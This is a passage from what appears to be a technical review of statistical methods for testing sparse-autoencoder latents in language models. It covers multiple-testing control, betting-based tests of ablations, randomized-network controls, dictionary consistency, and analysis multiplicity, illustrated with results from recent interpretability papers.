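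In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a method that suits this design. They train the autoencoder on text embeddings, each a single vector for a whole text, so dependence between tokens does not arise. They then select latents that predict a target, such as clicks on a headline, and have a language model describe each one. A description such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" is a hypothesis about what drives clicks. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) gives the lasso as one way to select latents, and adds known covariates to that step so that the latents have to predict the target beyond what the covariates already predict.

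Researchers can test such a hypothesis on new texts by having a language model judge whether each text fits the description. The result then applies to the described concept, and the latent may behave differently if the description is poor. On synthetic data with known answers, Movva and colleagues' method scored at least 0.06 higher than other methods on F1, which combines the share of proposed hypotheses that are correct with the share of true hypotheses that are found. On real data, it produced about twice as many significant findings. This suggests higher power, but a count of significant findings does not measure how many are false.

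### Testing every latent at once

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) reanalyses economics experiments in which participants received different treatments and then wrote something. The latents come from layer 12 of a Gemma language model, and the autoencoder was trained on other data. A latent counts as present in a participant's text if it fires on any token. Carlson drops latents that never fire in the sample, then tests whether the treatment changes how often each of the others is present. He does not select latents by their relation to the label.

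He controls the k-FWER, the probability of making k or more false rejections. The cut-off comes from a simulation called a multiplier bootstrap.

1. For each text, compute how far its contribution to every latent's statistic deviates from the average.
2. Multiply all the deviations of a text by one random normal number, and add them up over the texts.
3. Record the k-th largest absolute result among the latents.
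4. Repeat many times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cut-off.

The simulation keeps each text's deviations for all latents together, so it reproduces the correlations between latents without modeling them. A step-down version repeats the procedure after the first rejections and may reject more hypotheses. Carlson obtained the following results with the k-FWER limited to 5%.

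| Experiment | Texts | Latents tested | Rejected, k = 1 | Rejected, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert account of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| News article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Tweet about police funding | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Writing emails with ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

Setting k to 5 allows up to four errors and greatly lengthens the shorter lists. The bound also applies to individual lists, unlike an FDR bound. In at least 95% of repetitions there are at most four false rejections, which would be 2.5% of a list of 162 but 24% of a list of 17. Carlson also shows how to lengthen a list by allowing more errors. Adding the 13 next strongest latents to the 162 gives a list of 175. With the same confidence, at most 17 of these, or 9.7%, are false, even if all 13 additions are wrong.

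The guarantee is asymptotic and requires, among other conditions, that log⁵(pn)/n tend to zero, where n is the number of texts and p the number of latents. For the first experiment this quantity is about 1,100, ignoring constants, so the theorem gives little reason to trust the procedure at that sample size. Carlson recommends a placebo test, which assigns the treatments at random and counts the rejections, all of which are false. In the police funding experiment, the placebo tests suggested that the procedure was reliable even for k above 1,700, which is better evidence than the theorem, at least for this data set.

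These tests use the marginal null, so each near-duplicate latent can count as a separate rejection. The first experiment produced four separate latents about the war between Russia and Ukraine, and the ChatGPT experiment produced three for the phrase "I hope this email finds you well". The 128 rejections therefore represent far fewer than 128 distinct effects. This does little harm when describing how treatment changed the texts, and it prevents near-duplicates from hiding one another.

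Carlson sets aside 10% to 20% of the texts, but only to check the descriptions that a language model writes for the rejected latents. A second model reads each description and predicts which of these texts the latent fires on. Carlson calls a description good if more than 75% of the predictions are right. This threshold is too low for rare latents, because if a latent fires on 5% of texts, a model that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time. Precision and recall would show when a description passes this way, but Carlson defines them without reporting them for these experiments.

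### When the response is the model's own output

Guo and colleagues test latents against the log-probability that a language model assigns to a given answer. They use 7,063 prompts from eleven tasks to select latents, and another 1,755 to measure the effects of intervening on those latents. They make the selection with a version of disentangled feature importance, and find 39 latents for the task that includes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". As with other uses of this measure, a latent may be selected because it is correlated with one that matters.

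Pooling prompts with different answers can create misleading associations. A latent for Turkey may predict the log-probability only because the model is more confident about Turkish than about other languages, even if the latent is unrelated to how confidence varies among prompts about Turkey. Guo and colleagues therefore define their regression coefficients within groups of prompts that share a task, an answer and a length. When they pooled the prompts of a task instead, differences between these groups accounted for most of the typical coefficient.

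The latents do not completely determine the output, because the autoencoder's reconstruction error also affects later layers. Some randomness therefore remains once the latents are known, unlike in a test of all the inputs. Exact independence is still unlikely in a dense network, so tests of latents need a minimum effect size, just as tests of inputs do.

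## Testing latents by intervening on them

A latent can be associated with a model's output without affecting it. A researcher can test for an effect by changing the latent and rerunning the rest of the model. In this section, Y is the model's own output, such as the log-probability of an answer. A latent is null if a specified edit to it does not have a specified kind of effect on Y.

### The edits and the null

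Let h be the activation vector, zⱼ the latent's activation and dⱼ its decoder direction. Of the three edits introduced earlier, zero-ablation replaces h with h − zⱼdⱼ, mean-ablation replaces it with h + (rⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ for a reference average rⱼ, and steering replaces it with h + cdⱼ for a fixed number c. All three preserve the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Passing on the decoder's output instead of h would remove that error and change the model's output even without an edit.

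Let D be the output without the edit minus the output with it. The null can be that the mean of D is zero or that it is at most zero. When the edit sets the latent to zero, rejecting the second null means that the latent raises the output on average. As with tests of inputs, it is usually better to test for a minimum effect δ, with the null that the mean of D is at most δ.

These tests don't need a model of how the latents vary together, because the researcher sets the latent directly. They do need a random sample of prompts, a replacement value that suits the question, and a limit on how large D can be. Suppose an ablation lowers the output by 0.1 on 999 of every 1,000 prompts and raises it by 100 on the last one. The average of D is then slightly negative, but 82% of samples of 200 prompts miss the rare case and contain only positive values. No test can rule out such cases from the sample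 alone, so most tests use a bounded score, such as a probability.

Enkhbayar points out that interventions alone do not solve the problem of testing thousands of latents. With a fixed number of prompts, researchers can compute a p-value for each latent and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) does this for zero-ablations of latents that respond to a single vocabulary item, across six models and three families of autoencoders. But each ablation requires another run of the model, so researchers may prefer to stop once the evidence is strong enough.

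### Bets on paired ablations

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026), a poster at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, combines paired ablations with e-BH. Only the abstract is public, and it does not give the betting rule, but a simple version would adapt the betting game used earlier for named concepts. Each round would run a new prompt with and without the latent, scale the difference between the two runs to a number D between −1 and 1, and multiply the latent's wealth by 1 + λD, where the stake λ is between 0 and 1. The researcher could stop at any time and apply e-BH to the wealth of all the latents.

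If the average of D is at most zero, no stake makes the expected wealth grow, so the wealth is an e-process. This means it gives a valid e-value whenever the researcher stops, as long as the decision to stop uses only the results so far. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) notes that e-BH still controls the FDR if all the e-processes stop at the same time under this rule. The researcher can therefore watch every latent's wealth and stop when the list looks long enough, but can't combine one latent's wealth at prompt 50 with another's at prompt 80. To test for a minimum effect δ, the researcher bets on D − δ instead of D and slightly lowers the maximum stakes.

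Khera tested 89 latents at a level of 0.05. To select k latents, e-BH requires each to have an e-value of at least 89/(0.05k), or 1,780/k. The table shows how many prompts a latent would need with a constant stake of 0.5 and the same effect on every prompt.

| Latents selected | E-value each needs | Prompts if D = 0.2 | Prompts if D = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,780 | 79 | 753 |
| 6 | 297 | 60 | 573 |
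| 20 | 89 | 48 | 452 |

Strict thresholds require little extra data because wealth grows exponentially with the number of prompts. Even the e-value of about 655,000 needed for a lone discovery among 32,768 latents would take only 141 prompts with an effect of 0.2. Effects that vary between prompts take more prompts to detect.

The order of the prompts matters too. Suppose ablating a latent lowers the output by 0.2 on prompts about Mary and raises it by 0.2 on equally common prompts about John. The average effect is zero, so bets on randomly ordered prompts are fair. If all the prompts about Mary came first, the wealth would pass 297 after 60 of them, and a researcher who stopped there would make a false discovery.

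In a synthetic task where the true effects were known, Khera's procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs, and it found latents with larger effects more often. This is weak evidence by itself, since it is compatible with false discoveries in as many as a quarter of all runs. The main support for the claim that the procedure controls the FDR is the proof, which applies if the bets are fair.

The test on a real model used GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification (IOI) benchmark. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Khera's procedure selected six of the 89 latents. If Khera used the standard form of e-BH, each of the six had an e-value of at least 297. Knockoffs built from a normal distribution selected none on the same data.

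This comparison is weak evidence about which method is more sensitive. At a target of 5%, knockoff+ selects either no features or at least 20, so if Khera used the knockoff+ threshold with that target, the procedure could not have returned a list of six. The methods also test different hypotheses, since knockoffs measure association given the other latents, while ablation measures the effect of an edit.

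Five of the six selected latents have published interpretations that fit the task. That is encouraging, but knowing how many of the other 83 also fit would be more informative, especially if the candidates were chosen because they were active on IOI prompts. The choice of candidates also affects the guarantee, because the bets are no longer fair if a researcher picks the 89 latents with the largest ablation effects on some prompts and then bets on the same prompts.

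### Intervals that remain valid during the experiment

An e-process can also show how large an effect is. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) constructs confidence sequences for interventions. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every prompt, and with probability at least 95%, all of these intervals contain the true average. An ordinary 95% interval checked after every prompt will eventually exclude it.

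The method requires a score Y between 0 and 1, a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions. For each possible average m, it computes the wealth from a series of bets against m,

(1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(Y₂ − m)) × …

The 95% interval contains every m for which this wealth is below 20. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

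Asiaee applies this to groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small, again on IOI. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions. The experiment runs the model on a corrupted prompt but restores the selected heads to their activations from the original prompt. The score is the share of the difference between the original and corrupted outputs that restoring the heads recovers. With 13 heads, 102 prompts were enough to establish an average recovery of at least 90%, and 357 were enough for 95%. A simpler method, which uses only the range of the scores, needed 1,875 prompts for 90% and more than 2,000 for 95%.

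The betting intervals are narrower because the scores varied little. After 2,000 prompts, the betting intervals extended about 0.005 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.070 for the simpler method. In 500 simulated experiments per setting, including some with repeated checking, their coverage ranged from 93% to 100% and never fell below the nominal level.

Asiaee clips recoveries to between 0 and 1, which suits a claim that recovery is high but not a test for any effect. If restoring a component moves the output 20% of the way towards the original on half the prompts and 20% away on the other half, the average recovery is zero, but clipping raises it to 10%. A test for an effect should instead keep the sign and rescale the whole range.

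Researchers often want to test more interventions where an explanation has begun to fail. Asiaee lets them change how they sample interventions during the experiment, then weights the scores to correct the average. If an intervention has probability Π under the original distribution and q under the new one, its score gets weight Π/q. Sampling from the original distribution at least 70% of the time keeps every weight to at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

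This keeps the intervals valid, but it did not save prompts in the experiments. In one test of a digit classifier, adaptive sampling took 131 samples to confirm that an approximation was good, compared with 64 for ordinary sampling. In another, the better of two adaptive methods took a median of 118 samples over five runs to show that an approximation was poor, and ordinary sampling took 88.

For the same classifier, the answer depends heavily on the distribution of interventions, and each answer is correct for its own distribution. Asiaee compressed a layer from 512 units to 256, then replaced some of the remaining units' values with their values on another image and checked whether the compressed and original networks still agreed. For one compression method, they agreed in 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%.

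The basic guarantee covers one claim chosen in advance. For several claims, Asiaee suggests the Bonferroni correction and names e-value methods such as e-BH as the next step. With 89 latents at the 5% level, a latent must reach a wealth of 1,780 to pass under Bonferroni, but only 297 under e-BH if at least six latents reach that level.

### Why observational scores do not determine the effect

Guo and colleagues prove that ordinary prompts generally don't show what an edit would do, because an edit can move the activations in a direction in which they never vary across those prompts. Researchers therefore can't avoid many of these runs by using ordinary prompts instead.

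Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, that are equal on every ordinary prompt, and the output is x₂. A probe on x₁ predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but adding 1 to x₁ alone doesn't change the output. If the output were instead x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂), it would be the same as before on every ordinary prompt, but the same edit would change it by t. The observational data are therefore compatible with any value of t, so correlations, rank tests, probe weights and knockoff statistics, which are all computed from these data, can't determine the edit's effect.

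The experiments used evaluation groups of at most eleven comparable prompts, so the activations in each group varied in at most ten directions. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. More prompts would cover more directions. If the activations varied freely in every direction, an unlimited supply of prompts would determine the effect of a small edit, but real data sets are far from that limit.

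A researcher who has the model can compute the effect of small edits from its gradients. The first-order effect of an edit, which Guo and colleagues call its attribution, is the average over prompts of

(edit to h) · (gradient of the output with respect to h).

One backward pass per prompt provides the gradient, and the same gradient serves for every latent. Guo and colleagues compare this with the change that a linear probe predicts, which is its slope times the average size of the edit. They show that

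probe prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance.

- **Stein residual.** The slope across prompts may differ from the slope near each prompt. Suppose a latent's score and the output are both −1 on half the prompts and both 1 on the other half, but the output is flat near both values. The probe has a slope of 1, and a small edit has no effect.
- **Omitted-variable term.** The probe's slope includes the effects of everything that varies with the latent, while the edit changes only the latent. In the (X, X) example this term accounts for the entire gap. It also arises when a probe reads only the last position of the prompt and the latent fires earlier.
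- **Edit-gradient covariance.** The size of an ablation may vary with the model's sensitivity. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on half the prompts, where the output's sensitivity to it is 2, and both are 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the average edit of −0.5 by the average sensitivity of 1 gives −0.5, but the average effect of the ablation is −1.

These terms can partly cancel, so a probe may be right by accident. In practice the gap was large. The table covers the latents selected by the feature-importance method described earlier, and counts each latent once for every task it was selected for. The third column is the median ratio of attribution to probe slope, ignoring signs. The last two columns show how often each method predicted the correct sign of an ablation's effect.

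| Model | Selected latents | Attribution / probe slope | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe's sign accuracy appears worse than chance partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe uses only the last position, so it predicts no change for any latent that never fires there. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a noticeable attribution but a probe prediction at or near zero. The gradient's accuracy is more informative because it shows that a calculation that requires little compute can usually predict the direction of a real ablation's effect.

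For small steering edits, the gradient-based attribution matched the measured effect almost exactly. At five times the latent's largest observed activation, it differed from the measured effect by more than half the attribution for most latents, so gradients predict the effects of extreme steering poorly.

On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the top-ranked latent in Gemma-2-9B barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%, although that edit was only a quarter as large. That latent therefore lowers the probability of the answer on this prompt, and a one-sided test for latents that promote the answer isn't designed to detect it. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the gap between a latent's rank and the effect of ablating it but doesn't show how common such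 cases are.

They also used attribution to choose up to ten latents per task and measured the effect of ablating each set on new prompts. Ablating these sets had larger effects than ablating sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes in every combination of model and task. Attribution did better on average than the feature-importance method in three of the four models. Ranking by attribution has no error control, but it could supply the candidates for a betting test on new prompts.

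### Ablating latents that seem to have a meaning

Researchers often name a latent after the texts on which it fires most. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests how often such a name predicts the effect of an ablation. It trains autoencoders on two layers of Pythia-160M and two of Pythia-410M, and matches each latent with the next token most over-represented when the latent fires. It then ablates the 150 latents with the strongest over-representation in each of the four layers, using separate texts.

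If a latent contributes specifically to predicting a token, ablating the latent should raise the prediction loss more where that token comes next than elsewhere. The paper divides the difference between the two increases by its standard error, and counts a latent as supported if the result exceeds 1.96 and the loss for the token rises. Each latent has three control latents from the same layer, with similar firing rates and activation sizes but different associated tokens.

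Of 600 latents, 405 had enough data and a suitable control. Ablation supported 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The supported share was 24% and 54% in the two Pythia-160M layers, and 42% and 58% in the two Pythia-410M layers. Enrichment is therefore evidence of what a latent does, but it is far from sufficient.

The threshold of 1.96 is not corrected for multiple testing. A null latent exceeds it about 2.5% of the time, so 405 null latents would produce about ten false positives. Ablation supported about 182 latents, so the estimated share of false discoveries is at most 10/182, or about 5.5%. If the normal approximation is accurate, BH at a target of 10% would therefore have selected at least as many latents. The missing correction hardly affects the overall figure of 45%, but it makes the result for any single latent near the threshold doubtful.

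The controls' rate of 0.5% is lower than the 2.5% expected from null latents. This is probably because ablating a control does the most damage where its own token comes next, which pushes the difference below zero. The controls show that enrichment matters, but they don't measure the test's error rate for latents with an average difference of exactly zero.

The other 55% may still have an effect. To check the test's sensitivity, the paper ablated directions that should affect the chosen token according to the model's gradient. The test detected 90% of these in Pythia-160M, but in Pythia-410M the ablations often had the wrong relative effect, so failures there are hard to interpret. A second test, which activated latents where they are normally inactive, supported 65% of them, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. Some of that increase could be due to chance, because each latent had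 two opportunities to pass.

### Redundant latents and unnatural edits

Ablation can miss a latent that the model uses if another latent has the same effect. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two latents is active, and both are active on every prompt. Ablating either alone does not change the output, so a test that ablates one latent at a time selects neither. Ablating both changes the output from 1 to 0. Conditional tests fail similarly on exact copies, but ablation can fail this way even when the latents have different directions and the data are unlimited.

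*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found a milder version of this in GPT-2 on IOI. The latents most selective for particular names each contributed to predicting their name, but ablating fifteen of them together still left the model correct on 98% of prompts. The paper calls these latents "contributory rather than necessary". Rejecting the null of zero average effect supports only the claim that a latent contributes, although Khera describes the criterion as causal necessity.

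Testing groups would find more of these latents, but the computation grows quickly. The 89 candidates form 3,916 pairs. For a pair to be selected on its own, it would need an e-value of 78,320, which takes 119 prompts with the stake of 0.5 and effect of 0.2 used above. Testing every pair this way takes about 466,000 ablated runs. With 32,768 latents there are more than 500 million pairs, so researchers have to choose the groups in advance, for example by decoder direction or by attribution on other prompts.

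Ablation can also produce an effect that has little to do with how the model normally uses the ablated part. The LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports how ablating one attention head in Gemma-2-2B changed a latent's activation. Setting the head's output to zero reduced the activation by 57%, while setting the output to its average raised the activation by 7%. The author had already half-written an explanation that treated the head as the latent's source. The result comes from one layer of one model, and the author warns against relying on the exact effect sizes.

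One likely explanation is that the head's output has a large constant part that later computations depend on. Zero-ablation removes this constant along with the information that varies between prompts, while mean-ablation removes only the information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, instead replace a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss, so less of the damage comes from a badly chosen value. In a test with error control, the researcher would have to fit this constant on prompts not used in the test.

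Zero is a more natural value for a latent than for an attention head, because most latents are zero on most texts. But ablating one latent while leaving on the others that are usually active with it can produce a combination that never occurs on ordinary prompts. The risk of unusual activations is greater when steering a latent far beyond its normal range. Adding a random vector of the same length as the intervention is a useful control, because it shows how much of the change in output would come from any disturbance of that size.

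E-values make it easy to require evidence that a latent has an effect under several edits. A researcher can run separate bets for zero-ablation and mean-ablation on the same prompts and use the smaller wealth for each latent in e-BH. If either edit has no effect, the smaller wealth is at most that edit's wealth, so it is still a valid e-value. Each selected latent then has evidence of an effect under both edits, and a latent counts as a false discovery in the FDR bound if either effect is absent.

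## Learned candidates, untrained networks and analysis choices

An FDR bound takes the list of hypotheses as given. If researchers train a sparse autoencoder on separate texts, its latents are fixed functions of the activations, and the bound can hold even if the latents reflect nothing the network learned. A researcher can therefore control the error rate and still draw the wrong conclusion from the results. In this section, Y is an outside label unless stated otherwise.

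### Associations in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar test on BERT, with the trained weights replaced by random ones. It runs the network on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averages the activations over each sentence, and correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with the sentiment label. Some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05, and a probe also predicts the label better than chance.

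The correlations are the easier problem. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 is enough for a p-value below 0.05. According to the paper, few of these correlations are likely to survive a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) correction.

The probe's success probably reflects a real association rather than a false positive. Unlike a dead salmon, which takes in nothing from the photographs, a random network receives the words. Its activations for "terrible" differ from those for "wonderful", so they carry information about sentiment, and the null hypothesis of independence is false. If a direction has a true correlation of 0.1 with the label, the estimate is typically 1.7 standard errors from zero with 300 sentences and 10 standard errors with 10,000. Multiple-testing corrections are not meant to remove a real association like this one, even though it is not evidence about what the network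 learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described what each latent responds to, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated the latent. In many settings, especially with larger models, these judgments were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones. Accuracy was near chance in a control where each word received a new random vector every time it occurred.

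Latents in random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers", at every depth. In trained networks, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, and some of these latents still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has captured something the network learned in training.

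A latent that fires only on "terrible" could be a correct discovery in a test against sentiment labels, even if the network is random. Some of the 129 latents that Enkhbayar selected in Pythia-70M may be of this kind. Repeating the analysis on a randomized copy of the model would show how many latents it selects without any training. But that count would not estimate the number of false discoveries, since those latents may be correct discoveries too.

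### Testing against a randomized network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test for whether a result depends on training.

1. Choose a score, such as the accuracy of a probe, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Randomize the weights B times and repeat the whole analysis on each random network.
3. Compute the p-value from the rank of the trained network's score among all B + 1 scores, as in the conditional randomization test.

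The null hypothesis is now that the trained network's score comes from the same distribution as the scores of random networks. It replaces the null that the activations carry no information about the label.

The paper applies the test to probes on BERT, using 100 random copies of the network. Probes on every layer of the trained network predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The words of a review already reveal a lot about its sentiment, even without training, and the trained network's advantage grew in later layers. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, so no layer could have passed a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers at the 5% level. Passing would require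 at least 239 copies.

The choice of what to randomize determines what the comparison tests. The paper's experiment with Pythia-160M kept the trained word embeddings and randomized only the later layers. A probe for the latitude and longitude of named places explained about 45% of the variance when applied to the embeddings and about 38% when applied after the last random layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the final layers. Training therefore added some information in those layers, though much of it was already in the embeddings. Shuffling the labels instead of randomizing the weights would give an ordinary permutation test.

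This test is hard to apply to individual latents, because an autoencoder trained on a random network has no latent corresponding to, say, latent 26371 in the original. Researchers can instead compare summaries, such as the strongest association or the number of latents selected. Even with a rule for matching latents, a lone discovery among 32,768 latents at a target false discovery rate of 10% would require about 330,000 random networks, each with its own autoencoder.

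### When a second dictionary has no matching latent

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations, with different random starting weights, can learn different sets of directions, or dictionaries. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the agreement with a score called PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of m latents each, with directions dⱼ and d′ⱼ, it is

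(1/m) × max over σ of Σⱼ |cos(dⱼ, d′σ₍ⱼ₎)|,

where σ pairs every latent in the first dictionary with a different latent in the second. The score is 1 if the dictionaries contain the same directions in any order.

For TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest activations, the score was about 0.80 with 16,384 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M. Two random sets of 16,384 directions would score at most about 0.15. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is a favourable figure. They also cite earlier work where runs sometimes overlapped by as little as 30%.

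Agreement depends strongly on how often a latent fires.

| Activations per million tokens | Matched pairs | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

About 17% of the pairs had a similarity below 0.58. A language model rated how closely the descriptions of paired latents agreed, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs above 0.58 and at most 4.1 in each group of pairs below it.

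Latents from different training runs can match poorly even when neither is wrong. In a synthetic test with 80 true features and 160 latents, the dictionaries had a similarity of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 with each other. With more latents than features, each run can learn a different version of the same feature.

The FDR is an average over repetitions of the study that use new texts but the same dictionary. If a selected latent has no counterpart in a second dictionary, repeating the analysis with that dictionary neither confirms nor contradicts the discovery. A researcher can still test the original latent on new texts, because the original encoder can compute the latent's value on any text.

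Even a well-matched latent can be null in one dictionary but not the other, because the conditional null depends on the rest of the latents in each dictionary. For example, if only the second dictionary contains a near-duplicate of the latent, the null may be clearly false in the first and almost true in the second. The marginal null does not depend on the other latents.

Researchers can require evidence from both dictionaries by matching latents by direction, without looking at the labels, and using the larger of the two p-values for each pair. The larger p-value is valid for the null hypothesis that at least one of the two latents is null, so researchers can apply BH to the pairs under its usual conditions. Any discovery about a latent without a good match still applies only to that latent's dictionary.

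### Latents that respond to cue words

A latent can also have a real association but be given the wrong label. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied latents that seem to represent reasoning. They compared each latent's largest activation per text between 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning and 1,000 ordinary web texts, and kept the 100 latents with the largest standardized differences as candidates. In the main experiments, the candidates' average difference was between 0.68 and 1.04 standard deviations, depending on the model, layer and data. With 1,000 texts per group, even 0.68 is about 15 standard errors from zero, so a typical candidate would easily remain significant after correction for testing all the latents.

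Ma and colleagues then inserted into the web texts a few of the tokens that most activate each latent, sometimes with their usual context. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates by at least 0.2 standard deviations. The latents distinguish the two collections, so the list may contain no false discoveries. But the collections also differ in vocabulary, style and subject, and many of the latents may respond to words such as "wait" or "let" that are common in written-out reasoning.

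The paper gives an idealized reason why autoencoders might favour such cues. Suppose an activation vector has a cue of size 1 in one direction and other variation of total size 1 spread over 100 perpendicular directions, or about 0.1 in each. The sparsity penalty shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. With λ = 0.4, the cue's coordinate falls from 1 to 0.8. Only about 5% of the other coordinates stay nonzero, and together they retain about 1% of the other variation's original squared size.

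A language model searched for counterexamples to 248 candidates that hardly responded to inserted words. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but activated the latent, and it paraphrased reasoning so that the latent barely activated. Under this procedure, none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the search had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three counterexamples of each kind. The same search might also succeed against many latents that researchers consider well understood. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many latents.

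They also steered three latents and describe the effects as minimal changes or declines in accuracy. The declines were sometimes large. Steering one latent lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so steering probably disrupted the model's answers in general.

A better contrast would use texts with the same cue words in both groups, or include those words as covariates. Either approach controls only for the cues that someone thought to list.

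### Choices outside the correction

Correcting for the number of latents tested accounts for the hypotheses in one analysis, but researchers often try several analyses. Suppose someone tries four layers, three dictionaries and two ways of averaging over tokens, runs BH at 10% in each of the 24 combinations, and reports only the longest list. If every latent is null and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one analysis selects a latent is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or 92%. Every selection is false in this case, so the reported list has an FDR of 92% instead of 10%. Real analyses share texts, which would usually lower this figure, but the 10% bound no longer applies to the reported list.

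*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices matter for circuits, the sets of connections that researchers identify as producing a behaviour. Here the response is the model's own output. The study used GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task and varied the discovery method, ablation type, evaluation metric and other settings, all taken from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 returned a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour arises and how many components it involves.

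The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of combinations. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common (28%) attributed it to late layers. Fixing the metric reduced the disagreement to 59.4%, but fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, hardly changed it. A researcher who only repeats an analysis with new seeds would therefore miss most of the instability.

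The 73.2% overstates the problem, because the statements mention circuit size, and some settings produce circuits of 10 connections while others produce circuits of 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits, so the discovered circuits carry some information. But the 27.1% includes very large circuits, which always gave the same statement and so lower the figure. The study covers one model and one task, and more than half of the combinations produced no circuit, so these percentages may not apply elsewhere.

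One remedy is to include every analysis in the correction. With 24 analyses of 32,768 latents each and BH at 10%, a lone discovery would need a p-value of about 1 in 8 million or less, compared with about 1 in 330,000 for a single analysis. The 10% bound would apply to the combined list, so the researcher could not then report only the most interesting layer.

Some analysis choices, such as the importance score or the strength of a penalty, don't change the hypothesis being tested. For these, researchers can average each latent's e-values over the analyses and apply e-BH once, as Ren and Barber do over repeated knockoff draws. Different layers and dictionaries give different hypotheses, so their e-values can't be averaged this way.

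### Data splitting and pre-registration

Researchers can split the texts to choose the layer, dictionary, prompts and metric as well as the latents. They make these choices on one part, then run the chosen analysis once on the rest, with no correction needed for the analyses they discarded. Changing the analysis after seeing its result invalidates the false discovery bound. Splitting doesn't fix a confounded contrast, because the same cue words appear in both parts, and it doesn't show whether an untrained network would give the same result.

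Pre-registration means recording the hypotheses, analysis and decision rules before seeing the results. This prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis worked, but it doesn't make the result less sensitive to the choice of analysis. Mahale registered the whole set of combinations, along with the thresholds for judging the results. If Mahale had registered only one combination, the study would have reported a single conclusion, with no sign that other reasonable settings contradict it.

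New texts also can't show whether a claim holds for other networks. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud therefore registers predictions and tests them on newly trained models. In a study of small recurrent networks, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet their registered thresholds. A prediction about one proposed mechanism succeeded on 300 new models, with 97.8% precision and 92.0% recall. A comparable test for latents would require retraining both the language model and the autoencoder, which is feasible for small models but very expensive for large ones.
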